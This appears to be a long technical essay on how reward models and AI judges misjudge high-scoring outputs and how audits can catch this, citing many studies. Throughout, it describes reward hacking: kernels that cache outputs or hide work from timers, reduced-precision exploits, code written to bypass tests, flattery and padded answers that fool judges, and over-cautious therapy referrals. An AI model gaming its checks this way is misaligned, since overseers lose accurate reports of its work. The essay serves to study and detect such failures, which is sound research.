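So far the errors have had the same spread for good and bad outputs. Suppose instead that the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on right tax answers and 1 on wrong ones. All errors are normally distributed with mean zero, and half the answers are right. Given one right and one wrong answer, this reward model scores the right one higher 81% of the time.

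Of the answers that score 1, 77% are correct, compared with 67% at a score of 2, 34% at 2.5 and 6% at 3. Best-of-4 returns a correct answer 73% of the time, but best-of-100 does so only 43% of the time, which is worse than picking an answer at random.

The log-density of a normal error that produces score s from quality r is −(s − r)²/(2σ²) plus terms that don't involve s, where σ is the spread of errors at that quality. Expanding the square gives a term −s²/(2σ²) and a smaller term sr/σ². When σ is the same for all outputs, the s² term cancels and the sr/σ² term gives more weight to high-quality outputs. When σ varies, the s² term eventually dominates and gives the most weight to outputs with the widest errors. Gui and colleagues prove that Q then approaches the quality level with the largest spread. If that level is below average, strong enough selection gives worse results than no selection.

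Their simulations were consistent with this. When errors were widest for poor outputs, quality peaked at n between 4 and 32 in four of the six settings and then dropped. In the worst setting, it fell below the level of random choice. One of the four proxies still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Equal spread isn't a complete safeguard either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same variance and a zero average at every level of quality, but a heavier tail for worse outputs. Because quality has no lower limit in their example, the quality of the selected outputs keeps falling as selection gets stricter. For right-or-wrong answers, Gui and colleagues find that the group with the heaviest tail dominates the highest scores. If the tails are alike, the group with the widest errors dominates, and quality decides the outcome only if the widths also match.

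A reward model may score bad answers erratically, because answers can be wrong in many ways and the people who compared answers to train it may have seen only some kinds of error.

### How deep must an audit reach?

A fault at the very top of the ranking can hide from weak selection. Suppose two reward models have the same Q except in the top share δ of ranks. Their best-of-n results can differ only when the winner comes from that share, which has probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. Gui and colleagues use this to bound the difference in average quality by

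(highest quality − lowest quality) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ),

which is at most nδ times the range of quality. The fault stays nearly invisible until n is around 1/δ.

If the tax company's reward model gave its top 0.1% of scores only to worthless answers, best-of-16 accuracy would be at most 1.6 percentage points lower than if those scores went to perfect answers. The loss would be at most 9.5 points for best-of-100, but 63 points for best-of-1,000. The usual accuracy test would barely detect the fault, because only about 0.2% of random pairs include an answer from the top 0.1%.

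The depth of an audit should therefore match the strength of selection. About 63% of best-of-n winners come from the top 1/n of the starting model's ranking, and 95% come from the top 3/n. To vouch for best-of-100, the company should concentrate its labels on the top 3%, including some from well inside the top 1%. Labelling actual best-of-100 winners does this automatically. Either way, the company must score many answers for each one it labels, but scoring takes little compute.

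Reinforcement learning has no n, but it also determines how far into the starting chatbot's top scores the trained chatbot's answers fall. In the earlier example with a KL penalty of 0.5, a tenth of the trained chatbot's answers score higher than all but about one in 2,000 of the starting chatbot's answers. An audit that stopped at the starting chatbot's top 1% would cover the lower part of the trained chatbot's score range much better than the upper part.

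An audit of this kind can't certify stronger selection than it has tested. Gui and colleagues prove that for any best-of-n curve measured up to some n, another curve exists that matches it arbitrarily closely over that range and later falls back to the average of all outputs. Rare heavy-tailed errors are enough to cause such a fall. If a reward model misfires on one answer in 100,000, for instance because of an unusual format, and those misfires have a heavy tail, they will eventually account for nearly all the extreme scores. Making them half as common only doubles the n at which they start to matter. Gui and colleagues advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested.

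### When the relation itself changes

In all these cases the errors were there from the start, and a large enough sample from the starting model would contain the high-scoring failures in their proper proportion. Extremal Goodhart is different. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to extrapolation, and regressional Goodhart to interpolation. The shift to extremal Goodhart is sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate. A reward model that learned from one-page tax answers may make only small, well-behaved errors on them and still be useless on the twenty-page answers that training eventually produces.

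A proxy can fail at its highest scores even without random noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm that differed in a single setting. The proxy calculated user satisfaction the same way as the true goal, except that it underestimated how much past recommendations would shift a user's preferences. The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score (61,099) scored only 986 on the goal. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal. The gaps between proxy and goal also look heavy-tailed on a chart, so their shape alone won't always show whether they come from a changed relation between the two or from chance.

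### Which labels would tell the cases apart?

The shape of the errors can't be determined from the proxy scores alone. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes selecting boldly when the proxy scores for a prompt have a light tail and cautiously when they have a heavy one. The scores in that paper have a ceiling, and a heavy tail means that many answers score near it. Those answers might be excellent or overrated, and someone has to check them to find out which.

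When answers are either right or wrong, the four kinds of error above produce different patterns. The table again assumes that half of all answers are right. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the first three rows. In the last row, the standard deviation is 0.5 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones.

| Errors | Right answers in the top 1% | Right answers in the top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
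| Normal, independent | 95% | 99% |
| Laplace, independent | 80% | 80% |
| Student's t, independent | 73% | 56% |
| Normal, wider for wrong answers | 35% | 0.1% |

The most harmful pattern is the easiest to detect, because twenty labels from the top 1% would almost certainly distinguish 35% from 95%. Distinguishing a plateau from a slow return to the average is harder, because it takes several hundred labels to tell 80% from 73%. In the top 0.01%, that difference widens to 24 points and fifty labels would usually reveal it, but the company would have to score half a million answers to find fifty that rank so high.

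Gui and colleagues suggest another check, which uses more of the score range. For the answers that gold labels show to be wrong, the company plots the logarithm of the share that score above each level. The curve falls more and more steeply if the errors are normal, becomes a straight line if they are Laplace, and flattens if they have a heavy tail. The plot is a guide to selection only if right and wrong answers have the same error distribution, so the company should also plot the right answers and compare the two curves.

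Selection by score alone leaves the average quality at each score unchanged, whatever the shape of the errors. To check whether training has changed the relation between score and quality, the company can label fifty answers that score 3 from the starting chatbot and fifty from the trained one, using the same prompts. If the trained chatbot's answers are clearly worse, training has produced a kind of answer that the reward model scores too high and the starting chatbot rarely gave. Reading the failures also helps, because after an extremal failure the top scorers are more likely to share a visible feature, such as running to twenty pages. With independent heavy-tailed errors, they are close to a random sample of ordinary work, with the usual mixture of good and bad.

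## Where on the score range have reward models been found to err?

Researchers at Anthropic found that their reward models became less accurate when both replies in a comparison scored highly (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Crowdworkers talked to a chatbot and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on these choices, then measured how often each model scored the chosen reply higher in comparisons not used for training. This accuracy fell as they raised the score that both replies had to exceed.

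They proposed three causes, but the test could not distinguish between them. Sophisticated replies may be harder to tell apart. The training data contained few excellent replies. And two replies that clear a high threshold usually have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank than a random pair.

Ranking accuracy can drop a lot among high-scoring answers just because their scores are close together. In the earlier worked example with normal errors, the proxy correctly ranks 85% of random pairs, 70% of pairs from the top tenth of scores, and 66% of pairs from the top hundredth, even though the errors have the same spread at every score. A fairer test would compare accuracy across the score range using pairs with the same difference in score.

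Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the difference in score between paired responses. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, accuracy closely matched the probability implied by the scores. They later cite this plot as a sign that calibration worsens at higher scores, but the plot pools pairs from all score levels, so it can't show that.

The same ambiguity affects another of their results. Their final reward model was right on 74% of pairs from early chatbots, 70% of pairs from chatbots that used a reward model to pick their replies, and 67% of pairs from chatbots trained by reinforcement learning. Better chatbots produce replies that are closer in quality, so accuracy would fall somewhat even if the reward model's errors stayed the same size.

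### Scores that outran people's preferences

A reward model can rank high-scoring replies poorly without overstating their scores. To look for overstated scores, Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained chatbots by reinforcement learning against one reward model and had the other score the same replies. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave the higher average score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

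The second reward model is a weak substitute for a gold label because it was trained on the same kind of data as the first, so both may overrate the same features. The authors call the experiment inconclusive for this reason. The divergence between the two models reflects only the errors they don't share, so the true gap could be larger.

As a more direct check, the researchers had crowdworkers compare versions of the chatbot saved at different points in training, then converted their choices into chess-style Elo ratings. The reward model's scores predicted much higher ratings than the crowdworkers' choices produced.

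Part of that excess arose because the chatbot was trained and tested on different kinds of conversation. In training, it added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworkers' test, the competing versions had also written the earlier replies. Scoring the crowdworkers' conversations removed a significant part of the excess. The rest remained when the researchers recalculated the ratings from the reward model's choices instead of its scores, so converting scores into ratings does not explain it.

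This is good evidence that the scores overstated the quality of optimized replies. It is weaker evidence about whether the error depends on how high the score is, because the average score and the chatbot's distance from its starting point rose together during training.

For example, in an earlier version of the project, the chatbots' harmlessness scores had climbed into the upper tail of the scores in the training data, while their helpfulness scores remained in the usual range. Many of these chatbots told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful of two replies, so the data contained little guidance on what an excellent reply to a sensitive question would be.

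### Can a rubric tell great answers apart?

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a proxy's accuracy separately for strong and weak answers. The proxy was a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt and weighted by importance. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked which criteria an answer met, and the proxy score was the weighted share of criteria met. The gold label was GPT-4.1's own choice between two answers. The table shows how often the rubric agreed with that choice on 1,000 prompts.

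| Rubric | High-reward pairs | Low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four pairs of great, diverse answers | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The researchers counted ties as wrong, so an accuracy of 40.3% does not necessarily mean that the rubric usually scored the worse answer higher. If 30% of the high-reward pairs were ties, for example, the rubric would have been right on 58% of the others. Ties are a particular risk with strong answers, because both may meet every criterion. In one medical example, two great answers tied until the researchers' method added a criterion requiring a call for urgent imaging.

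The high-reward pairs also came from Qwen3-8B, while the low-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B-Base, the same model before it was trained as an assistant. The base model's answers may well vary more in quality, which would make them easier to rank. The 26-point difference therefore can't be attributed to score level alone.

Comparisons within a column avoid this problem because the pairs stay the same. Refining the rubric with one pair of great answers raised agreement by 5.5 points on high-reward pairs and 0.5 points on low-reward pairs. Refining it with one pair of good answers raised agreement by a little under 2 points on both. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 5.5-point gain is probably real, but the smaller ones could be noise. The original rubrics seem to have lacked criteria that tell strong answers apart, and the great answers seem to have helped supply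 them.

Better rubrics also improved the trained model. On medical questions, its win rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 21.7% with the original rubrics to 34.4% with rubrics refined using great, diverse answers, and its performance held up for longer before declining. Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains to the rubrics' greater accuracy at high scores. Accuracy may not fully explain them, because the rubrics refined with diverse answers gave the best training results despite agreeing slightly less often on high-reward pairs than those refined without that diversity.

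Their mathematical argument is a reason to care about the top of the score range even if errors are no larger there. If the starting model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the KL penalty has strength 0.1, 63% of an ideally trained model's answers come from the starting model's top tenth, so errors on the rest matter much less.

The faulty proxies in this argument reverse the order of the best answers. If a proxy reverses only the top tenth, even unlimited optimization selects an answer at the 90th percentile of quality. A hack can do far more damage because it moves a bad answer to the top of the proxy's ranking.

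### Where selection did harm

Gui and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring answers were worse than average. They used PPE, a public dataset of four AI models' answers to questions with checkable solutions. The questions cover five tasks (mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code), and each has 32 answers. For each of the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, the researchers compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring with the share among all 32.

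In 59 combinations, the top eighth was at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Top eighth compared with average | Best n, up to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 |
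| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 |

Random guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly. These reward models barely distinguished correct code from incorrect code across the whole score range, not just at the top. With 32 answers per prompt, however, the test could not detect a fault limited to the top 1% of scores.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. With Eurus-7B, quality peaked at n = 2, and by n = 32 the share of correct programs had fallen by 5.9 points (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). With the first four reward models in the table, choosing an answer at random would have been better than any amount of selection.

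The result also depended on which model wrote the code. The eighth of programs that Eurus-7B scored highest was 13.0 points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also did well on some models' programs and badly on others'. An audit of one chatbot's high-scoring outputs may therefore reveal little about another's, even with the same reward model and task.

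The wrong programs that reached the top were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to include a description of what the function did. They contained examples or assertions less often. The researchers did not test whether adding these features would raise a program's score.

### A failure caused by the input format

In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. Four reward models scored each answer, first with the question and then without it. No reward model showed a statistically clear decline when it saw the question. One, Tulu-3 8B, failed when it saw only the answer.

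| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Top 1% compared with average | Best n, up to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 |
| Answer alone | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 |
| "Question omitted" notice and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 18 by exact calculation |

When the reward model was given the answer without the question, the share of correct selections fell by 6.0 percentage points between n = 4 and n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The likely cause is the unusual format, because the researchers had presented the answer as if a user had written it. Putting a notice in place of the question largely restored performance, so the missing question does not explain the drop. The same change did not cause this problem in other reward models.

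By the exact calculation, quality peaked at n = 3, which means it began to fall near the 75th percentile of scores. The highest-scoring outputs were worse than average, but an audit limited to them would have missed how far down the score range the problem extended.

### Did it take labels from the top to predict trouble?

To test whether their measure was useful in practice, Gui and colleagues split the PPE prompts into two halves. If the top eighth was worse than average in one half, they used that half to choose a limit on n, then tested the limit on the other half. In the six combinations with a bad top eighth, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 points compared with best-of-32. The gain averaged 0.85 points over all 65 combinations. A softer rule, which picks answers at random but favours higher ranks, did almost as well.

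Using each half in turn gave 130 tests, and a limit clearly helped in nine of them. The researchers compared possible warning signs by their AUC, the probability that a sign ranks a random case where the limit helped above a random case where it did not. The quality of the top eighth had an AUC of 0.983 and ordinary rank accuracy had 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. In this dataset, a company could have found nearly all the cases where a limit helped without checking the top eighth separately.

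Gold labels were still necessary, because computing rank accuracy also requires them. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing.

That result limits what one can infer from the shape of the scores. Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small model based on Pythia 1.4B, without using gold labels. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify.

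Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so the researchers also ran an automated search for inputs that Starling would score highly. The highest score it found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. A chatbot that gave this top-scoring answer 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search found none of the extremely high scores, reachable at low KL divergence, that make heavy tails dangerous.

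Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but high-scoring answers can still be bad. Gui and colleagues also tested Starling 7B-alpha, and on code its top-scoring eighth of answers was the worst of any reward model in their study. The two studies used different texts, so its scores on code could have a different shape. But light tails offer little protection when a reward model ranks wrong programs above right ones, or when its errors vary more for bad answers.

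### Which way do the errors lean?

AI judges that accept or reject an output give only two scores, so they can overrate only the outputs they accept and underrate only the ones they reject. Studying these judges can't reveal whether the gap between score and true quality grows steadily with the score, but it can reveal which kind of mistake is more common.

*OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Accepting an incomplete task was the most common mistake for every judge, making up two-thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors. A few stricter judges, including GPT-5.2, caught more failures but rejected more successes. These proportions depend on how many failures the test contains, since a judge can wrongly accept only a failed output.

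Persuasion can also lead judges to score answers too high. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges assessed proposed answers under several formats, some with a single model arguing for its answer. Endorsements of wrong answers made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models, task and format. With one-sided argument on a set of reasoning puzzles, the judge in a pair of Gemini models endorsed a wrong answer in 18.3% of cases and rejected a right one in 0.8%. When the judge worked out the answer itself without reading an argument, the figures were 13.3% and 10.8%. The argument slightly reduced total errors, but a larger share of them were endorsements of wrong answers.

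Reward models that give numerical scores can also be confidently wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared a standard reward model with one trained on graded preferences, using the public test RewardBench. The standard model misranked 433 pairs, some by as much as 20 points. Under the usual formula, a 20-point lead implies a chance of about one in 500 million that people would prefer the other answer. The model trained on graded preferences misranked 282 pairs, none by more than 2.5 points, though its errors may be smaller partly because its scores are on a smaller scale. These figures don't show where on the score range the errors occur, because a large misranking could mean that the worse answer scored far too high or that the better one scored far too low.

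Some overlap between the scores of good and bad answers does not necessarily make selection harmful. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) found substantial overlap between a reward model's scores for right and wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gui and colleagues tested four other reward models on GSM8K, varying the number of answers (n) from which the model selected. With the question visible, all four reached their best result between n = 12 and n = 24, and by n = 256 accuracy had changed by less than a point. Errors among the highest-scoring answers offset the benefit of sampling more answers but did not clearly lower accuracy.

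### Is the gap largest at the top?

Studies have fairly consistently found that reward models rank high-scoring outputs less accurately, but this is little help in estimating how much larger the errors are there, because outputs with similar scores are hard to rank even when errors are the same size across the score range. Evidence that selecting the highest-scoring outputs does harm is much more limited. It comes mainly from code, and from reward models that ranked code poorly across the whole score range.

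Neither study shows whether the highest scores are the most overstated, because neither measured the gap between score and quality at each score while holding the chatbot fixed. In the normal model, answers in the top tenth are overstated by 0.39 on average, but their quality is still 1.57 above the mean, so they would easily pass Gui and colleagues' test. The 59 combinations that passed are therefore compatible with a gap that is largest at the top. So is Bai and colleagues' finding that scores were higher than crowdworkers' preferences justified. For now, theory supports the prediction of a larger gap at the top better than direct measurement does.

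A direct way to measure where reward models err is to group outputs by proxy score, obtain gold labels in each group and report the average signed gap between score and label. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses measures close to this for reward models that score unfinished solutions. The score is a predicted chance of success and the gold label is the share of sampled continuations that succeed, so both run from 0 to 1. One measure penalizes only overestimates. Two others divide the scores into equal intervals and average the calibration errors, one weighting each interval by its number of outputs and the other weighting all intervals equally.

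The weighting matters when high scores are rare. Suppose the highest of ten score intervals contains 1% of outputs and overstates their chance of success by 0.30, while every other interval is off by 0.02. The average error is 0.023 if intervals are weighted by number of outputs and 0.048 if they are weighted equally, both far below 0.30. To detect the error at the top, an auditor needs to examine that interval separately, with enough gold labels there to measure it.

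## What do audits of the top scores catch and miss compared with uniform audits?

An audit meant only to find errors should find as many hacks as possible per gold label, even if the sample isn't representative of all outputs.

Suppose the tax chatbot has written 10,000 answers, of which 100 are hacks, and all the hacks are among the 500 highest-scoring answers. A uniform audit of 100 answers finds one hack on average and has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of finding none. One in five of the top 500 answers is a hack, so an audit of 100 of those finds about 20. For a 95% chance of finding at least one hack, the company must label 299 answers in a uniform audit but only 14 in an audit of the top 500.

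Now suppose the 100 hacks all score just below the top 500. A top-score audit finds none, even if the company labels all 500 answers. The uniform audit still has a 63% chance of finding at least one, because its chances depend on how common hacks are, not on how they score.

Errors don't have to be very concentrated at the top for a top-score audit to find more of them than a uniform audit. If a share h of all outputs are hacks, and a band containing a share b of the outputs contains a share s of the hacks, the hack rate within the band is hs/b, which is higher than h whenever s is larger than b. If only 10 of the 100 hacks are in the top 5%, labeling 100 outputs there would find two hacks on average, twice as many as a uniform audit. Even labeling every output in the top 5% would miss the other 90 hacks.

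If the company labels 100 answers sampled uniformly and finds no hacks, it can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of all answers are hacks. If it samples the 100 answers from the top-scoring 5% instead, the same limit applies only to that 5%, and the company learns nothing about the rest.

### How wide should the band be?

The table shows how many hacks 100 labels find on average when 1% of outputs are hacks.

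| Where the hacks score | Top 5% audited | Top 10% audited | Top 20% audited | Uniform audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 90th to 95th percentile | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 80th to 90th percentile | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Bottom half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling the band's width at worst halves the number of hacks found, but a band that is too narrow can miss all of them. A company that doesn't know where the hacks are should therefore choose a fairly wide band.

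GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on graphics processors, show why checking the very highest scores is useful but not enough. Their proxy score is usually the speedup over a standard version. In early runs for *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), reported speedups sometimes exceeded 1,000 times because a kernel could store its outputs on the first run and return them afterwards. *CUDA-L1* (2025) found that 82 of 250 kernels written by a model in training did work that the timer did not measure, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. Sorting kernels by speedup would probably reveal such cases quickly.

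Other hacks score much lower. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took the fastest correct kernel from every five attempts, applied stricter tests and a fairer speed comparison, and audited all 453 kernels that still beat the standard version. Two AI judges agreed on flagging six, and a manual review confirmed four of these as hacks, with speedups of 8.3, 4.3, 1.1 and 1.02 times. An audit of only the largest speedups would have missed the last two, which barely beat the standard version. More than four kernels were probably incorrect, because eight that only one judge flagged contained invalid algebra that happened to pass the tests.

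The most common exploit in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which accounted for 259 of 589 rejected submissions, was calculating at lower numerical precision than the task required. This makes a kernel faster, but not necessarily so fast that its speed looks implausible.

Within the chosen band, the company should pick answers at random instead of working down from the highest score, because small differences in score may carry little information. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared genuine and exploitative outputs that had rewards above 0.85. Exploits outnumbered genuine outputs by 74 to 32 for flattery, 109 to 10 for excessive length and 303 to 2 for gaming code tests, but the two groups' rewards overlapped heavily.

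According to the paper's own detector, exploits eventually made up 26% to 42% of all the trained models' outputs. At 42%, even a top-score band made up entirely of exploits would yield only 2.4 times as many exploits per label as a uniform sample. Top-score audits have the greatest advantage when exploits are rare.

### Should the ranking be within each prompt?

If the company ranks all the answers together, answers to easy questions can fill the top of the ranking. Suppose half the questions are easy, and their answers score one standard deviation higher on average than answers to hard questions. About 90% of the top 5% of all answers come from easy questions, on which the chatbot may rarely cheat.

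Scores from different questions may not be comparable, because a reward model usually learns only from comparisons between answers to the same question. Best-of-n also compares only answers to the same question. Ranking answers within each question avoids the problem, but with eight answers per question, the narrowest band is the top eighth.

Ranking outputs within each prompt can also uncover hacks that strongly influence training despite unremarkable scores. *Kevin* (2025) describes early experiments in which a small model copied the standard program instead of writing a kernel. When the model couldn't produce a correct kernel for a task, the copies were probably the only outputs with a positive reward. The training method compared outputs for the same task, so it strongly reinforced the copies.

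Near-duplicates are a problem under either ranking, because optimized models often repeat themselves. Suppose the top 500 answers fall into 50 groups of ten near-copies. Labeling 100 answers at random would reach about 45 groups, whereas labeling one answer per group would cover all 50 with half as many labels. The company could then use the other 50 labels on second answers from the groups, since near-copies can differ in quality. They can also differ in how well they fool a proxy. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) studied 14 families of answers that could fool an AI judge, and found that the acceptance rate of a particular wording could differ from its family's average by as much as 67 percentage points.

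### When every accepted output ties for the top

A pass-or-fail proxy gives every accepted output the same top score. A top-score audit therefore samples from a group that contains every hack, but that group may be a large share of all outputs. If the proxy accepts half of all outputs, labelling only accepted ones finds twice as many hacks per label as a uniform audit. Improving on that requires information other than the score.

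The task itself can provide that information. Zhang (2026) showed this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* by training small coding models on 250 Python tasks. The proxy was a suite of about three tests per task, and a suite of about 105 additional tests served as a stricter check. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. There was at least one such program on 77 tasks.

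During training of the main model, 45.9% of rewarded programs on those 77 tasks failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. An auditor choosing among tied programs would have found about 22 times as many failures per label on the flagged tasks. Just 18 tasks accounted for about half of the errors.

But 16 programs are too few to show that a task is clean, especially if most of them fail the original tests. Zhang calculates that if four programs pass and all four are sound, the true failure rate could still be as high as 60%. Programs produced during training later exposed failures on 74 tasks that had seemed clean.

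### How TestJack reuses what an audit finds

Different attempts at a task often contain the same mistake, so finding it once can expose many bad outputs. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system based on this idea. An AI agent reads a coding task and a program that passed the benchmark's tests, looks for requirements the program may violate, and writes a new test for each suspected fault. A test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it, the audited program fails it, and a second agent agrees that the task requires the tested behaviour.

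The researchers first audited all 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks. TestJack refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%), which lowered the measured success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

In a cheaper version, an AI agent first writes new tests for requirements that the benchmark's tests miss. It works from the task description, the existing tests and the reference solution, and doesn't see any attempts. The system then picks a passing attempt uniformly at random and audits it in full. If any test exposes a fault in that attempt, the system runs it on all the other passing attempts at the task. The researchers allowed up to three rounds per task on three of the benchmarks, which had 128 tasks and 2,931 passing attempts in total, so at most 384 attempts (13%) received a full audit. This version caught 72.4% of the attempts that the complete audit had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost,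 while the initial tests alone caught only 13.4%.

Reusing a test also repeats its mistakes on other attempts. The audit that reused tests refuted 1,863 attempts, and the complete audit agreed with only 49.2% of those refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, which don't make clear whether an attempt had to meet the test's requirements. GPT-5.5 performed both audits, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with an expert would be.

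Choosing attempts at random also limits what a few rounds of auditing can find. If 40% of the passing attempts at a task share a fault that a full audit would recognize, three random audits have a 78% chance of finding it. If only 10% share it, the chance is 27%. Tasks with several unrelated faults need more rounds, and some rounds are used on sound attempts. On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long software tasks that contributed only 28 passing attempts, the reduced audit caught only 40% of the attempts that the complete audit refuted.

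### What counts as an error?

Audits of passing code report very different error rates, partly because they apply different standards. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, TestJack refuted 7.6% of passing attempts, while maintainers recruited by METR would have declined to merge roughly half of the 265 passing changes they reviewed, even after adjustment for their strictness. Those changes were written by older models, and the maintainers could reject them for poor style or for breaking other code, as well as for failing to solve the problem.

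An audit that looks only for deliberate cheating can miss programs that are wrong for other reasons. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports an audit of 1,300 attempts, 132 of which submitted code clearly meant to bypass the tests. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, so none earned a reward. But TestJack refuted 15 of the 28 passing attempts it examined there. Both results can hold, because a program can be wrong without being an exploit, and the benchmark's own audit could detect only exploits that left traces. The 15 refutations are less certain than they look, though, because they all come from two tasks with vague descriptions.

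### What top-score audits can't see

A top-score audit leaves out good outputs that received low scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* suggests that this omission can be large for code. Engineers judged 34.1% of tasks in the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark to be broken. Tests that let incomplete work pass were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Most of the other broken tasks had overly strict tests, or descriptions that omitted or contradicted what the tests required, so reasonable work could fail. An audit of accepted programs would mostly miss those faults.

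Auditors can look for valid outputs that were wrongly rejected by labelling rejected outputs too. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers reviewed one randomly chosen attempt per task by hand and compared their verdicts with the test results. Auditors can also create difficult cases deliberately. For the benchmark in Lu, Pan and colleagues' *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), task authors tried to write a bad solution that would pass and an unusual but valid one that would fail.

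A top-score audit can also miss an error that later training will make common. For example, a clumsy hack may get a middling score now but a top score once the model refines it. Uniform audits can miss hacks that are rare. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, some judge-fooling answers made up only 0.3% of the examples used to prepare the starting model. If the model gave such an answer at that rate, a uniform audit of 100 outputs would miss it 74% of the time. The researchers found every family of judge-fooling answers that could win by sampling 4,000 outputs, about 5% of those generated in one training run.

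Rewarding errors during training does not always make them more common. In Zhang's experiment, in 12% to 14% of the groups of attempts with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the additional tests, so all the positive reinforcement went to programs that failed them. Yet the overall share of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 in a follow-up with two of the three models.

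Neither kind of audit can reveal an error that the person or model supplying the gold labels also makes. In the earlier normal example, an answer that scores 3 has an expected gap of 0.6. If half the variance of the reward model's errors came from features that mislead the tax adviser in the same way, the audit would measure a gap of only 0.3. More labels from the same adviser would not correct this. This problem is worse for top-score audits, because selecting high scores also selects for those misleading features.

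AI labellers may be least reliable on the errors of strong models. Zhang asked two advanced models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests. Their AUCs were 0.89 and 0.79 on programs by a small model, but only 0.62 and 0.64 on programs they had written themselves (guessing would give 0.5). They did about as poorly on each other's programs, so the low scores seem to be due more to the programs than to any bias towards their own work.

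Stricter tests can be wrong too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that failed the additional tests and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs and time limits.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found a similar problem when using a language model to write new tests for 11 weak tasks. An AI judge declared 10 of the tasks repaired, but 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct solution. After those tests were discarded, only three tasks still counted as repaired. Rajan then ran every new test on the correct solution before showing it to the judge and had the model replace any that rejected it, which raised the number of repaired tasks to nine.

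## Does disagreement among reward models show where the errors are?

A disagreement audit selects the answers that several reward models (an ensemble) score most differently. When two models give an answer very different scores, at least one of them must be wrong. This audit uses more information than a top-score audit, which can't find errors at lower scores or choose among outputs that tie for the top.

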